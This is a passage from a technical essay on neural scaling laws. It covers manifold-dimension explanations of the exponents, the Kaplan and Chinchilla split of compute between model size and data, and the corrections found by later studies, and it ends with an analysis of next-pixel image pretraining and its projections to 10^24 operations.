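If the constant approximates entropy, the exponent describes how quickly the remaining error falls with scale. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed that the exponent depends on the number of independent ways the data can vary. Photographs of one face each contain thousands of pixel values, but they might differ only in pose, lighting and expression. Mathematicians describe such data as lying on a manifold, a curved surface inside the much larger space of all possible images. The number of independent directions on the manifold is its intrinsic dimension, d.

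The argument treats learning as approximating a smooth function on this surface, which it models as a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A model with N parameters can divide the cube into about N smaller cubes, each with sides of length s = N^(−1/d). If the model uses a linear approximation within each small cube, its error there is proportional to s², so its squared error is proportional to s⁴ = N^(−4/d). The KL divergence grows with the square of small errors in the probabilities, so it follows the same power law, with exponent 4/d.

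Learning high-dimensional data takes many parameters because, in d dimensions, halving the side of the cubes requires 2^d times as many. By the same argument, when d is large, even a huge increase in parameters shrinks the cubes only modestly, so the trend can continue over many orders of magnitude.

The exact statement is an inequality, α ≳ 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan expected equality for a function with no special structure, and faster improvement for simpler functions. They checked one such case by adding a function of three inputs to a separate function of six. The data then has nine dimensions, but a network can learn the two functions separately, and the exponent matched the value for six dimensions instead of nine.

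In Sharma and Kaplan's main test, a randomly initialised "teacher" network computed a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of different sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited artificial data. Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' final layer, and found that 4/α was close to d throughout. Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, also fit this relation, although overfitting made their exponents harder to measure.

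For the 2020 experiments, the inequality turns each exponent for model size into a minimum dimension of 4/α:

- at least 17 for 8×8 images and for video (α = 0.24)
- at least 31 for 32×32 images (α = 0.13)
- at least 57 for text (α = 0.07)

The values for images are plausible. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated that ImageNet photographs have an intrinsic dimension of 26 to 43, although each contains 150,528 numbers. For ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32×32 pixels, they found about 15 to 22. Taken literally, the lower estimates contradict the theory, which requires at least 31. But they come from small subsets with two classes of object each, while Henighan and colleagues trained their models on a far more varied collection. Sharma and Kaplan also warned that such estimates become unreliable above about 20 dimensions and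 are usually too low.

Pope and colleagues showed that intrinsic dimension affects learning. They generated pictures of two dog breeds, varying the number of free variables from 16 to 128, and trained classifiers to tell the breeds apart. Pictures with more free variables required more training examples, but enlarging the pictures without adding information made almost no difference. The ordering mostly held on real photographs, though they concluded that dimension is not the only property that matters. These results are for classifiers, which can ignore much of the detail that a generative model must predict.

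The video value shows that d cannot simply be the dimension of the data. The video frames used the same 16×16 codes as the still images, whose exponent of 0.13 implies at least 31 dimensions. A clip of 16 frames surely varies in more ways than a single picture, yet the minimum for video is only 17. Sharma and Kaplan had a narrower definition in mind, in which the manifold for an autoregressive model contains only the features needed to predict the next token. This could explain the lower value, since most of a video frame resembles the previous one and fewer features may be enough. Under this definition, however, measurements of whole images are only a loose test of the theory.

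Text fits the predicted relation between exponent and dimension worst. Sharma and Kaplan used an exponent of 0.076, which implies at least 53 dimensions, and measured 90 or more inside a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The measurement satisfies the inequality but is far above the minimum, and they said they did not know why. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, they measured a dimension of only about 7, so a single number may not describe text.

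The mismatch grows when the fit includes a constant. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* obtains a model-size exponent of 0.35 from the Chinchilla data, which lowers the minimum from 57 dimensions to about 12. Since the measured dimension is 90, a minimum of 12 is almost no constraint. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024), however, proves a related bound for Transformers on low-dimensional data and reports that intrinsic dimension does predict how language models scale with both model size and data. Its experiments rest on a simplifying assumption about how smooth the underlying function is, and it does not explain the exponent for compute.

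### From dimensions to spectra

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, 2021) extended the theory to dataset size and narrowed the conditions under which the dimension d should matter. When either data or model size is the bottleneck and the other is plentiful, the exponent for the scarce quantity depends on the data and is proportional to 1/d. Increasing the plentiful quantity gives a different power law, with an exponent of 1 for data or for network width, whatever the dataset. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that the two power laws apply in the same regime, because at any point one quantity is the bottleneck and the other is not.

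For very wide networks, which behave like linear models, Bahri and colleagues replaced the dimension with a spectrum, which lists how much variation lies along each independent direction, from largest to smallest. If the variation along the i-th direction falls as i^(−(1+a)), the loss falls with exponent a for both model size and dataset size. A spectrum is often easier to measure than a dimension. The spectrum of a smooth function on a high-dimensional manifold generally falls slowly.

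The exponent again followed 4/d on artificial data, but they described the relation for standard image datasets as "less clear." In two further experiments, merging the 100 classes of a photograph collection into broader ones left the exponent for dataset size unchanged, while adding random noise to the pictures changed it strongly. The exponent therefore seems to depend mainly on the images and hardly on the labels.

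*On the origin of neural scaling laws* challenges the idea that power laws in the loss must come from a manifold or from power laws in the data. Its Transformers learned random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. This data contains no power laws, and its discrete tokens form no obvious manifold. The loss still followed a power law plus a constant, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential fits had errors about 7 and 24 times larger, respectively.

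The structure of the data did affect the exponents, even if it is not what makes the curve a power law. For model size, the exponent was 0.98 on the crudest imitation of text, 0.55 on text from a one-layer Transformer, and 0.50 on both text from a two-layer one and real text. The exponent for the amount of data changed much less, from 0.55 to 0.41.

The exponent also depends on the network. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) models the exponent as a term from the spectrum of the images multiplied by an efficiency factor for the network. It infers different factors for different designs from the same exponents it sets out to explain, so the factors are not an independent test of the model.

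### A prediction for text

The most precise theory so far concerns language and dataset size. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from two measurements of text. The first is how fast the entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls toward its final value. The gap shrinks as n^(−γ). The second is how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, which follows n^(−β) for tokens n positions apart.

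A model can use a correlation only if it is larger than the random fluctuations in the data, which are of the order of D^(−1/2) for a dataset of D tokens. The model can therefore detect correlations up to the distance n at which n^(−β) equals D^(−1/2), which gives a usable context of n* = D^(1/(2β)) tokens. On this account, more data helps because it lengthens the usable context, and substituting n* into the first law shows that the reducible loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

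| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent for data, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained Transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their uncertainty over most of the range, without any adjustment. The theory also correctly predicted that the learning curves for different context lengths would fall on a single curve after rescaling, which is a much stricter test than fitting a straight line to a few points.

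The theory covers neither model size nor compute, and the usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues needed trained models to estimate γ, though they estimated it from the effect of context length, not of more data. They also rescaled the total loss without subtracting its final value. Fits that include a constant give higher data exponents for text, averaging 0.41 on the Chinchilla data, so it is unclear whether the theory would predict those as well.

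The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. They also mention artificial data on which convolutional networks improve faster than Transformers. If real data behaves similarly, a better architecture could raise the exponent.

The theory also does not yet account for the image exponents, because it requires prediction to improve as a power of the amount of context, and the 2020 image models did not show this.

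## Dividing compute between model size and data

The compute curves in the 2020 paper assume the best model size for each compute budget. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing the size also fixes the number of training tokens. Henighan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the number of training tokens, regardless of the type of data. Later work on text found that the same conclusion was largely due to how researchers had counted parameters and set up training.

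### The best model size in 2020

Henighan and colleagues found the best model size for each compute budget from the same overlaid learning curves they used for their compute fits. A small model improves quickly and then levels off. A larger model improves more slowly at first because it uses more compute per token, but it reaches a lower loss. They took the model size at each point on the lower hull of these curves, the convex boundary running beneath them, and fitted a power law relating model size to compute, N ∝ C^β.

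| Data | β | Best model size at 1 petaflop-day | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (fit by Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.73 | 1.3 billion | 9 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.64 | 310 million | 150 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.75 | 310 million | 150 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.65 | 210 million | 330 |
| Images, 16×16 VQ codes | 0.64 | 280 million | 180 |
| Images, 32×32 VQ codes | 0.70 | 260 million | 210 |
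| Video | 0.71 | 300 million | 160 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 110 million | 1,300 |

The last two columns come from evaluating the published fits at 1 petaflop-day and using C = 6ND. The values are rough because rounding in β alone can change the number of tokens per parameter by about 30%.

The models of captioned images gave exponents of 0.70 and 0.72. Henighan and colleagues had not expected such different kinds of data to give such similar exponents. If a model sees each token once, the dataset size D grows with compute C as C^(1−β), where β is the exponent for model size, or equivalently with model size N as N^((1−β)/β). They found that D typically grows as N^0.4, so a model ten times larger would need only about 2.5 times as much data.

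Models with the same exponent can still need different amounts of data. On the same fits, the best model of 32×32 images trains on nearly 40 times as many tokens per parameter as the best text model. The exponent determines only how the number of tokens per parameter changes with compute. At 1,000 petaflop-days, that number would fall to about 42 for these images and 0.4 for text. Henighan and colleagues cautioned that they had not yet trained models in the range where the best split of compute uses far fewer tokens than parameters.

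### Two trends that cannot both continue

This slow growth in data conflicted with another of their results. For small images, they had measured L(D), the lowest loss a large model reaches on a dataset of D tokens, however many times it trains on them. A run that processes only D tokens in total cannot reach a lower loss than L(D).

For 16×16 images, the best model size was about 2.8 × 10⁸ × C^0.74 parameters, where C is compute in petaflop-days. With models of that size, ten times the compute covers only 1.8 times as many tokens, so training on ten times as many tokens takes nearly 8,000 times the compute. As compute grows, the loss predicted by the fitted compute curve therefore falls faster than L(D), the lowest loss that a dataset of D tokens allows. If both trends continue, the compute curve eventually passes below L(D), which would require a model to reach a lower loss than its data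 allows.

The text exponents of Kaplan and colleagues lead to the same contradiction. Ten times the compute should lower the loss by 11%. But the number of tokens grows only 1.9 times, which lowers the best attainable loss by only 6%, given a data exponent of 0.095. The predicted loss therefore has to meet the best attainable loss eventually, however far apart they start. The crossing point is hard to locate because changing the exponent for model size by 5% moves it a long way.

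Henighan and colleagues suggested that the compute curve would bend before the crossing. They offered this as a plausible hypothesis but did not test it. In their plots, the learning curves of larger models ran closer to L(D), so these models learned more from each token in a single pass. Once one pass extracts nearly everything from the data, enlarging the model further barely lowers the loss, and only new data helps much. The compute curve would then follow L(D), and the best split would shift towards data.

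The shift towards data did come, but at compute budgets already within researchers' reach. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, which removes most of the conflict. If tokens grow as C^0.5, the best attainable loss for text falls by 10.4% for every tenfold increase in compute, almost as fast as the 10.9% on the compute curve. This is only a rough check, since both text exponents come from the experiments now in doubt.

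A commenter on *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, remarked that the newer scaling law apparently resolves the contradiction. The algebra supports this. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible loss, A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the one in the table above. For any finite model, A/N^α is positive, so the loss always stays above E + B/D^β, the value for an infinitely large model on the same data. The curves cannot cross. That is a property of the formula, though, and not evidence that the formula is correct at scales nobody has tried.

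The original hypothesis may still be partly right. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the best model size grow slightly more slowly at their largest compute budgets, a change in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

### Short runs read from long ones

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a warm-up and then lower it so that the parameters can settle. Henighan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps followed by a decline to a tenth of the peak. They estimated the loss for small compute budgets from the loss partway through long runs, where the learning rate is still high and the loss is higher than in a run planned to end there.

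Kaplan and colleagues had done much the same with text, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw this as a reason for the high exponent in Kaplan's work. If short runs look worse than they should, small amounts of data look less useful than they are. At small budgets, this shifts the apparent optimum towards smaller models trained for longer. The distortion fades at larger budgets, where the readings come from later in the schedule. The apparent best model size therefore starts too low and catches up, so it seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

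In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues instead compared models trained with equal compute. They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations (0.07 to 35 petaflop-days). For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, gave each one the number of tokens that used up the budget, and matched its learning-rate schedule to that number. A budget of 1.2 × 10^20 operations, for example, is enough to train a model with 250 million parameters on 80 billion tokens, one with 1 billion on 20 billion, or one with 4 billion on 5 billion.

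For a fixed compute budget, plotting final loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve called an IsoFLOP profile. Models at the left end are too small to make full use of their data, and models at the right end are too large to be trained on enough of it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each curve and took the model size at its minimum as the best for that budget. A power law fitted to the nine minima gave N ∝ C^0.49 and D ∝ C^0.51, where N is model size, D is the amount of training data and C is compute.

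The difference between exponents of 0.5 and 0.7 is large in practice. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and then gets 1,000 times more compute. With an exponent of 0.7, the next model should have about 126 billion parameters and train on about 160 billion tokens, which lowers the ratio from 20 tokens per parameter to 1.3. With an exponent of 0.5, it should have about 32 billion parameters and train on about 630 billion tokens, which keeps the ratio at 20.

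### What caused the high exponent

The decay of the learning rate turned out to matter little. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the discrepancy to the embeddings, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of the parameter count and which grow with the vocabulary and the width of the network. Pearce and Song approximated the total as

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

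where N excludes embeddings and the constant comes from the models of Hoffmann and colleagues. By this formula, a model with 1 million parameters outside its embeddings has 5.7 million in total, while one with 1 billion has 1.05 billion. Going from the first to the second multiplies the partial count by 1,000 but the total by only about 180. A study that uses the partial count overstates how fast its models grow, and it also understates the compute of the small ones.

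Pearce and Song then simulated training curves from the corrected Chinchilla formula, in which the best model size grows as C^0.51. When they used the small model sizes of the earlier study and, like that study, left embeddings out of the parameter count, the exponent rose to 0.78. With the originally published constants, it rose from 0.46 to 0.74. They also trained five small language models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. The exponent stayed at 0.49 when each model had six separate runs with matched learning-rate schedules instead of one run at a constant learning rate.

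These models were tiny, but a much larger set of experiments supports the main points. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the high exponent and then corrected the procedure step by step. They did more than 900 training runs on two web text datasets, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters.

| Procedure | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
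|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 text study | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate. The output layer, which computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, accounts for about 10% of the computation in the largest models but about 90% in the smallest. Leaving it out of the compute count makes small models appear to use far less compute than they do.

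The warm-up distorted the results because it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, so small models had to train past their best stopping point to finish it. Beyond that point the best number of tokens grew only slowly, so it seemed that nearly all the extra compute should go to larger models. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of model parameters. The final correction was needed because batches of about 524,000 tokens left the small models with only a few hundred training steps.

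At every stage, including the one that gave 0.86, they looked for the best model size at equal compute. IsoFLOP profiles therefore don't remove the bias by themselves; the training setup and the compute count must also be sound.

The parameter count explains less than half of the fall from 0.86 to about 0.50, whereas Pearce and Song found that it could explain nearly the whole gap. One reason is that Pearce and Song explained Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the raw exponent of 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues had made the adjustment by estimating how much compute their large batches wasted. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old parameter count and long warm-up, they got an exponent of 0.72.

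That last experiment is also the closest parallel to the 2020 work on images and video. Henighan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each model size, but they too did not count the output layer and used a long warm-up. For text, those choices produce an exponent near 0.7 even when the true value is close to 0.5.

The explanation may not fully apply to images, because the output layer grows with the vocabulary. In an image model of width 128 with 786,000 parameters, an output layer for 256 colour values adds only about 4% more parameters. One for a text vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would add more than eight times as many parameters as the model already has. For pixels, the warm-up is therefore the more likely source of bias in all but the smallest models. In the 2020 video experiments, the warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, or 2,000 tokens per parameter for a model with 786,000 parameters.

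Porian and colleagues corrected only the text experiments, and in 2024 they called it an open problem whether equal growth holds for vision. Their runs were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues. They tuned their settings for 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio, though their own analysis suggests this effect is small.

### Corrected estimates from diffusion models

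Two studies from 2026 applied the corrected approach to large visual diffusion models, which are not autoregressive. A diffusion model turns noise into an image or video in steps, processing all its tokens together. Its loss in these studies is a squared error, not a cross-entropy in nats. The results are therefore relevant to dividing compute in visual models generally, but they do not directly correct the 2020 exponents.

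*ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained text-to-image models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using 10^19 to 10^22 operations. It found that model size and data should both grow with the square root of compute, at about 200 image tokens per parameter. Each 512×512-pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens, so a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on about 195 million images. Other ways of fitting the curves changed the ratio by at most about 17 tokens per parameter, although the team excluded the smallest model as an outlier.

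This is ten times the usual ratio for text. For autoregressive models of pixels, Chickering and colleagues cite a similar range of 200 to 400 tokens per parameter from Yan and colleagues (2025). They also report that Liang and colleagues (2024), in an earlier study of diffusion models, favoured increasing model size faster than data. The runs in that study used less than 10^19 operations, so estimates from small runs may have been misleading here, as they were with text.

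With the same compute, training on twice the recommended number of tokens per parameter raised the loss by less than 0.5%, while training on too few tokens raised it much more. Chickering and colleagues call overtraining "nearly free", but that percentage is of the total loss. If only a tenth of the total loss were reducible, a 0.5% increase in the total would be a 5% increase in the reducible part.

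Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, studied images and video separately with the three methods of Hoffmann and colleagues. The networks in *Chimera* use only some of their parameters for each token, and N is the number used.

| Method | Images: N | Images: D | Video: N | Video: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower boundary of the training curves | 0.505 | 0.484 | 0.564 | 0.431 |
| IsoFLOP profiles | 0.481 | 0.511 | 0.555 | 0.444 |
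| Formula fitted to all losses | 0.516 | 0.484 | 0.544 | 0.456 |

The values are exponents for compute. The split is close to even for images and leans slightly towards model size for video. By the IsoFLOP estimate for video, the best use of 1,000 times more compute is to train a model about 46 times larger on about 21 times as many tokens. Ge and colleagues suggest that a video model needs the extra capacity to follow objects and camera movement from frame to frame, but they did not test this explanation.

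The lean towards model size is less certain than the agreement between the three methods suggests, because they all use the same 30 training runs. When Ge and colleagues repeatedly refitted the formula to random subsets of the models, the middle 80% of the video exponents ran from 0.47 to 0.80. That range includes both an even split and the 0.71 that Henighan and colleagues reported for video. For images the range was only 0.50 to 0.55, well below every image exponent in the 2020 paper.

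Both teams kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, so they could read losses partway through a run without the mismatched learning-rate decay that had worried Hoffmann and colleagues. Both also used rules to adjust training settings to model size. The two studies agree more closely on how fast data should grow with compute than on how much data to use. The image formula of Ge and colleagues implies about 80 tokens per parameter at 10^21 operations, compared with 200 for Abra. Differences in architecture, image resolution and parameter counting could all contribute to that gap.

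## Predicting images pixel by pixel

The closest re-test of the 2020 image results is *Rethinking generative image pretraining* (2025), from Google DeepMind. Yan, Liang and colleagues trained autoregressive Transformers on raw pixels and compared different model sizes at equal compute. They also examined whether the best split between model size and data depends on the task, and projected how much compute next-pixel prediction would need to compete with the usual ways of training image models.

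### The 105 runs

Their models treat each pixel as one token, whereas the 2020 models used three tokens per pixel. A 16×16 image is therefore 256 tokens, a 32×32 image is 1,024 and a 64×64 image is 4,096. The pictures came from JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million varied images.

Yan and colleagues made 105 training runs, using five base models with 10 million to 449 million parameters, each in seven versions and at three resolutions. The versions are the base model and six variants that double or halve its depth, its width or both, so they range from an eighth of the base model's size to eight times its size. All seven versions get the same compute, so the smaller ones train on more images. Each budget is enough to train the base model on roughly 25 million images and the smallest version on about 200 million. The collection contains more images than that, so repeated data does not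 affect the results. At 32×32 pixels, the budgets run from 1.6 × 10^18 to 7 × 10^19 operations (0.02 to 0.8 petaflop-days). At 64×64, they are four times as high.

For each budget, Yan and colleagues looked for the best model size by three measures. The first is the loss on the next pixel.

The second is accuracy on a linear probe, a test of how well a model's internal activations describe a picture. They froze the trained model and trained a linear classifier on the activations from one layer to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They tried many layers and learning rates and kept the best result. The best layer is usually in the middle of the network or later. At the largest compute budget for 32×32 images, it was layer 16 of 36.

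The third measure is the quality of completed images. The model receives the top half of a photograph and fills in the bottom half pixel by pixel. A separate image-recognition network, DINOv2, then turns the real and the completed pictures into lists of features. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ for the two sets of features, the Fréchet distance between them is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

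A lower distance means that the completed pictures are, as a group, more like real ones.

### Results at 32×32 pixels

| Measure | Exponent for model size | Exponent for training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Next-pixel loss | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Image completion | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Henighan and colleagues had found that, at this resolution, the model size that minimizes loss grows as compute to the power 0.65. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be about 89 times larger and trained on 11 times as many tokens under that 2020 exponent, but 45 times larger and trained on 22 times as many under the new one. The new exponent puts the best split for pixels much closer to the even split known from text.

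The best split of compute between model size and training data may be even closer to equal than measured, because Yan and colleagues used the same peak learning rate and batch size of 512 images for every model size. For text, Porian and colleagues got closer to an even split once they tuned these settings for each size, but nobody has done the same for pixels. The long warm-up that distorted the older studies is not a concern here, since warm-up takes up only about 6% of training for the best models at the smallest budgets, and less at larger ones.

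The fits have an R² of about 0.999, but each of the 32×32 fits in the table uses only four points, spanning a 16-fold range of compute. When the team added a fifth, smaller budget to compare resolutions, the model-size exponent for accuracy dropped from 0.56 to 0.53. That shift is a better guide to the fits' precision than R², and it shows that a difference of 0.01 between the exponents for loss and accuracy is not meaningful. The gap between accuracy and completion is more credible because it also appears at 64×64 pixels.

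When models are judged by loss, the best ones train on more than 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for text. Yan and colleagues attribute this to how little a single pixel conveys, since it could belong to a cat, a car or the sky, whereas the word "cat" stands for an animal with fur and whiskers. This is plausible, although the ratio also depends on how much of the data each token covers. For classification at 64×64 pixels, they project that the ratio falls as compute grows, to about 110 tokens per parameter at 10^22 operations and 26 at 10^24, which is close to the ratio for text.

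To test the fits, the team trained two more models with 3.5 × 10^20 operations each, five times the largest 32×32 budget. One used the model size and amount of data that the fits predicted would be best for classification, and the other used those predicted to be best for completion. Classification accuracy was 46.41%, compared with a predicted 46.39%, and the Fréchet distance for completion was 240, compared with a predicted 244.

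This is strong evidence that performance is predictable over that range, though agreement to within 0.02 percentage points must be partly luck. It is weaker evidence about the best split, because the team trained no larger or smaller models at the new budget for comparison, and near the bottom of an IsoFLOP profile, a model of a somewhat different size performs almost as well.

### More pixels, larger models

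The loss per pixel is hard to compare between resolutions, so Yan and colleagues used accuracy and completion for this part of the study. The exponents for model size rise steadily:

| Resolution | Model size, for accuracy | Model size, for completion | Images, for accuracy | Images, for completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 32×32 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
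| 64×64 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

With ten times the compute, the best classifier for 16×16-pixel images is 2.9 times larger and trains on 3.5 times as many images. For 64×64-pixel images, the best classifier is 4.6 times larger and trains on only 2.2 times as many.

An image at 64×64 pixels gives the model 4,096 predictions to learn from, 16 times as many as at 16×16. From these the model can learn much of what it would from a smaller version of the image, such as the overall layout, plus textures and edges that the smaller version lacks. Yan and colleagues argue that each image therefore provides a richer training signal, and that once there are enough images, another one adds relatively little. The model must also relate many more pixels to one another, some of them thousands of tokens apart, which takes capacity. On this account, extra compute helps more when it is used to train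 a larger model than when it is used to train on more images.

They did not test this explanation separately. It also doesn't explain why the 2020 exponents showed no such trend. Those exponents describe the loss and came from a flawed procedure, so they are weak evidence against the new pattern. But the evidence for the new pattern comes from one family of models at three small resolutions, and extending it to ordinary photographs would be a guess.

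Higher resolution improved completions throughout. Part of that gain comes from the measure, which in this comparison used real photographs at full resolution. A model that produces 16×16 images gets a high distance from those photographs because its images lack detail, however well it predicts pixels.

Classification accuracy rose clearly from 16×16 to 32×32 pixels but only slightly from 32×32 to 64×64, and the team concluded that it levels off beyond 32×32. Their projections don't fit that conclusion well, because they put accuracy at 64×64 six points higher than at 32×32 by 10^24 operations. That gap comes entirely from extrapolation. The projected lines give nearly the same accuracy, about 45%, when extended back to 2.8 × 10^20 operations, the largest budget the team used at 64×64.

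### How much more data generation needs

In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, the best amount of data for 32×32-pixel images grows with compute C as C^0.51 for completion and C^0.44 for classification. Ten times the compute thus requires 3.2 times as much data for completion and 2.8 times as much for classification, a difference in growth of about 17%. These exponents do not support the claim, made in the paper's abstract and repeated in its lay summary, that the best setup for generating images requires data to grow "three to five times faster" than the best setup for classifying them. If both tasks started from the same amount of data, compute would have to grow more than six-million-fold before completion needed three times as much data as classification.

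What does differ by roughly the stated factor is the amount of data at a given budget, as the projections show:

| Resolution | Compute (operations) | Images for classification (billions) | Images for completion (billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 10^22 | 2.33 | 5.19 | 2.2 |
| 16×16 | 10^23 | 8.18 | 18.51 | 2.3 |
| 16×16 | 10^24 | 28.6 | 65.97 | 2.3 |
| 32×32 | 10^22 | 0.48 | 1.47 | 3.1 |
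| 32×32 | 10^23 | 1.4 | 4.92 | 3.5 |
| 32×32 | 10^24 | 4.1 | 16.4 | 4.0 |
| 64×64 | 10^22 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 2.8 |
| 64×64 | 10^23 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 3.4 |
| 64×64 | 10^24 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 4.1 |

The ratios come from the projected model sizes, which are given to more digits than the image counts. For classification at 32×32 pixels and 10^22 operations, Yan and colleagues report 0.58 billion images, but C = 6ND gives 0.48 billion for their projected model of 3.39 billion parameters. All their other entries agree with this formula to within rounding or a few per cent, so 0.58 is probably a misprint.

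A developer who wants good completions at 32×32 or 64×64 pixels should therefore use about three to four times as many images as one who wants good classification, and a model three to four times smaller. The ratio grows slowly with compute. The team's explanation is that a classifier needs abstract categories, while a generator must also learn textures and rare details, which takes more varied examples. They conclude that no single split of compute is best for a model that has to do both, and this still holds after the correction.

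### The projection to 10^24 operations

Yan and colleagues extended their trends to 10^24 operations, about 11,600 petaflop-days.

| Resolution | Accuracy at 10^22 | Accuracy at 10^23 | Accuracy at 10^24 | Distance at 10^22 | Distance at 10^23 | Distance at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 43.1% | 48.8% | 54.4% | 922 | 867 | 813 |
| 32×32 | 60.1% | 69.6% | 79.0% | 461 | 394 | 327 |
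| 64×64 | 62.7% | 73.8% | 84.9% | 237 | 165 | 93 |

The most accurate of these models would have 81 billion parameters and train on half a billion 64×64 images, not many more than the 300 million in JFT-300M. For completion at the same resolution, the best model would need about 2 billion images, seven times as many as JFT-300M contains. The team concluded that compute, not data, limits next-pixel prediction, because so many pictures exist online. This is convincing at 64×64 pixels, but at 32×32, completion would take 16 billion images and still give a much worse result.

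They describe the projection as reaching 10,000 times beyond the tested range, though the factor is about 2,900 when measured from their largest run. The projection assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy, about 11 at 64×64 pixels and 9.5 at 32×32. The 32×32 measurements lie close to such a line, with best accuracies of 32.7%, 37.6%, 39.8% and 46.4% as compute rises from 1.2 × 10^19 to 3.5 × 10^20 operations. But the line must eventually bend, because at 64×64 it would pass 100% at around 2 × 10^25 operations. The Fréchet distance also has a limit. Real photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels are already at a distance of 49.6 from the originals, and the projected line reaches that value at about 4 × 10^24 operations. A gradual bend could easily begin before 10^24 operations.

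Some larger next-pixel models allow a rough check. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues trained a series of Transformers called iGPT on low-resolution images, also with one token per pixel. Their batch sizes and numbers of steps imply that each model processed 128 million images. The table below gives each model's compute, calculated from C = 6ND, and the last column extends the lines of Yan and colleagues to the same compute.

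| Model | Parameters | Resolution | Compute (operations) | Measured accuracy | Accuracy on the projected line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT-S | 76 million | 32×32 | 6.0 × 10^19 | 41.9% | 39% |
| iGPT-M | 455 million | 32×32 | 3.6 × 10^20 | 54.5% | 46% |
| iGPT-L | 1.4 billion | 32×32 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 60.3% | 51% |
| iGPT-XL | 6.8 billion | 64×64 | 2.1 × 10^22 | 68.7% | 66% |

All four models did better than the line. The three smaller ones probably did so because they trained on ImageNet, which was also used for the test, while Yan and colleagues trained their models on JFT-300M. The lead was smaller for iGPT-XL, whose training set also included 100 million web images. Its size is close to the projected best for its compute, about 6.4 billion parameters. Its result suggests that the line is roughly right up to 60 times the compute of Yan and colleagues' largest run, though 10^24 is nearly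 50 times higher still.

The iGPT series also gives a reason for caution about the projection. At 48×48 pixels, iGPT-L reached 65.2% with about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. iGPT-XL used nine times as much compute and scored only 3.5 points higher, about a third of the gain assumed in the projection. The two models were trained on different data, which may explain some of the shortfall, so this isn't clear evidence of a bend in the trend.

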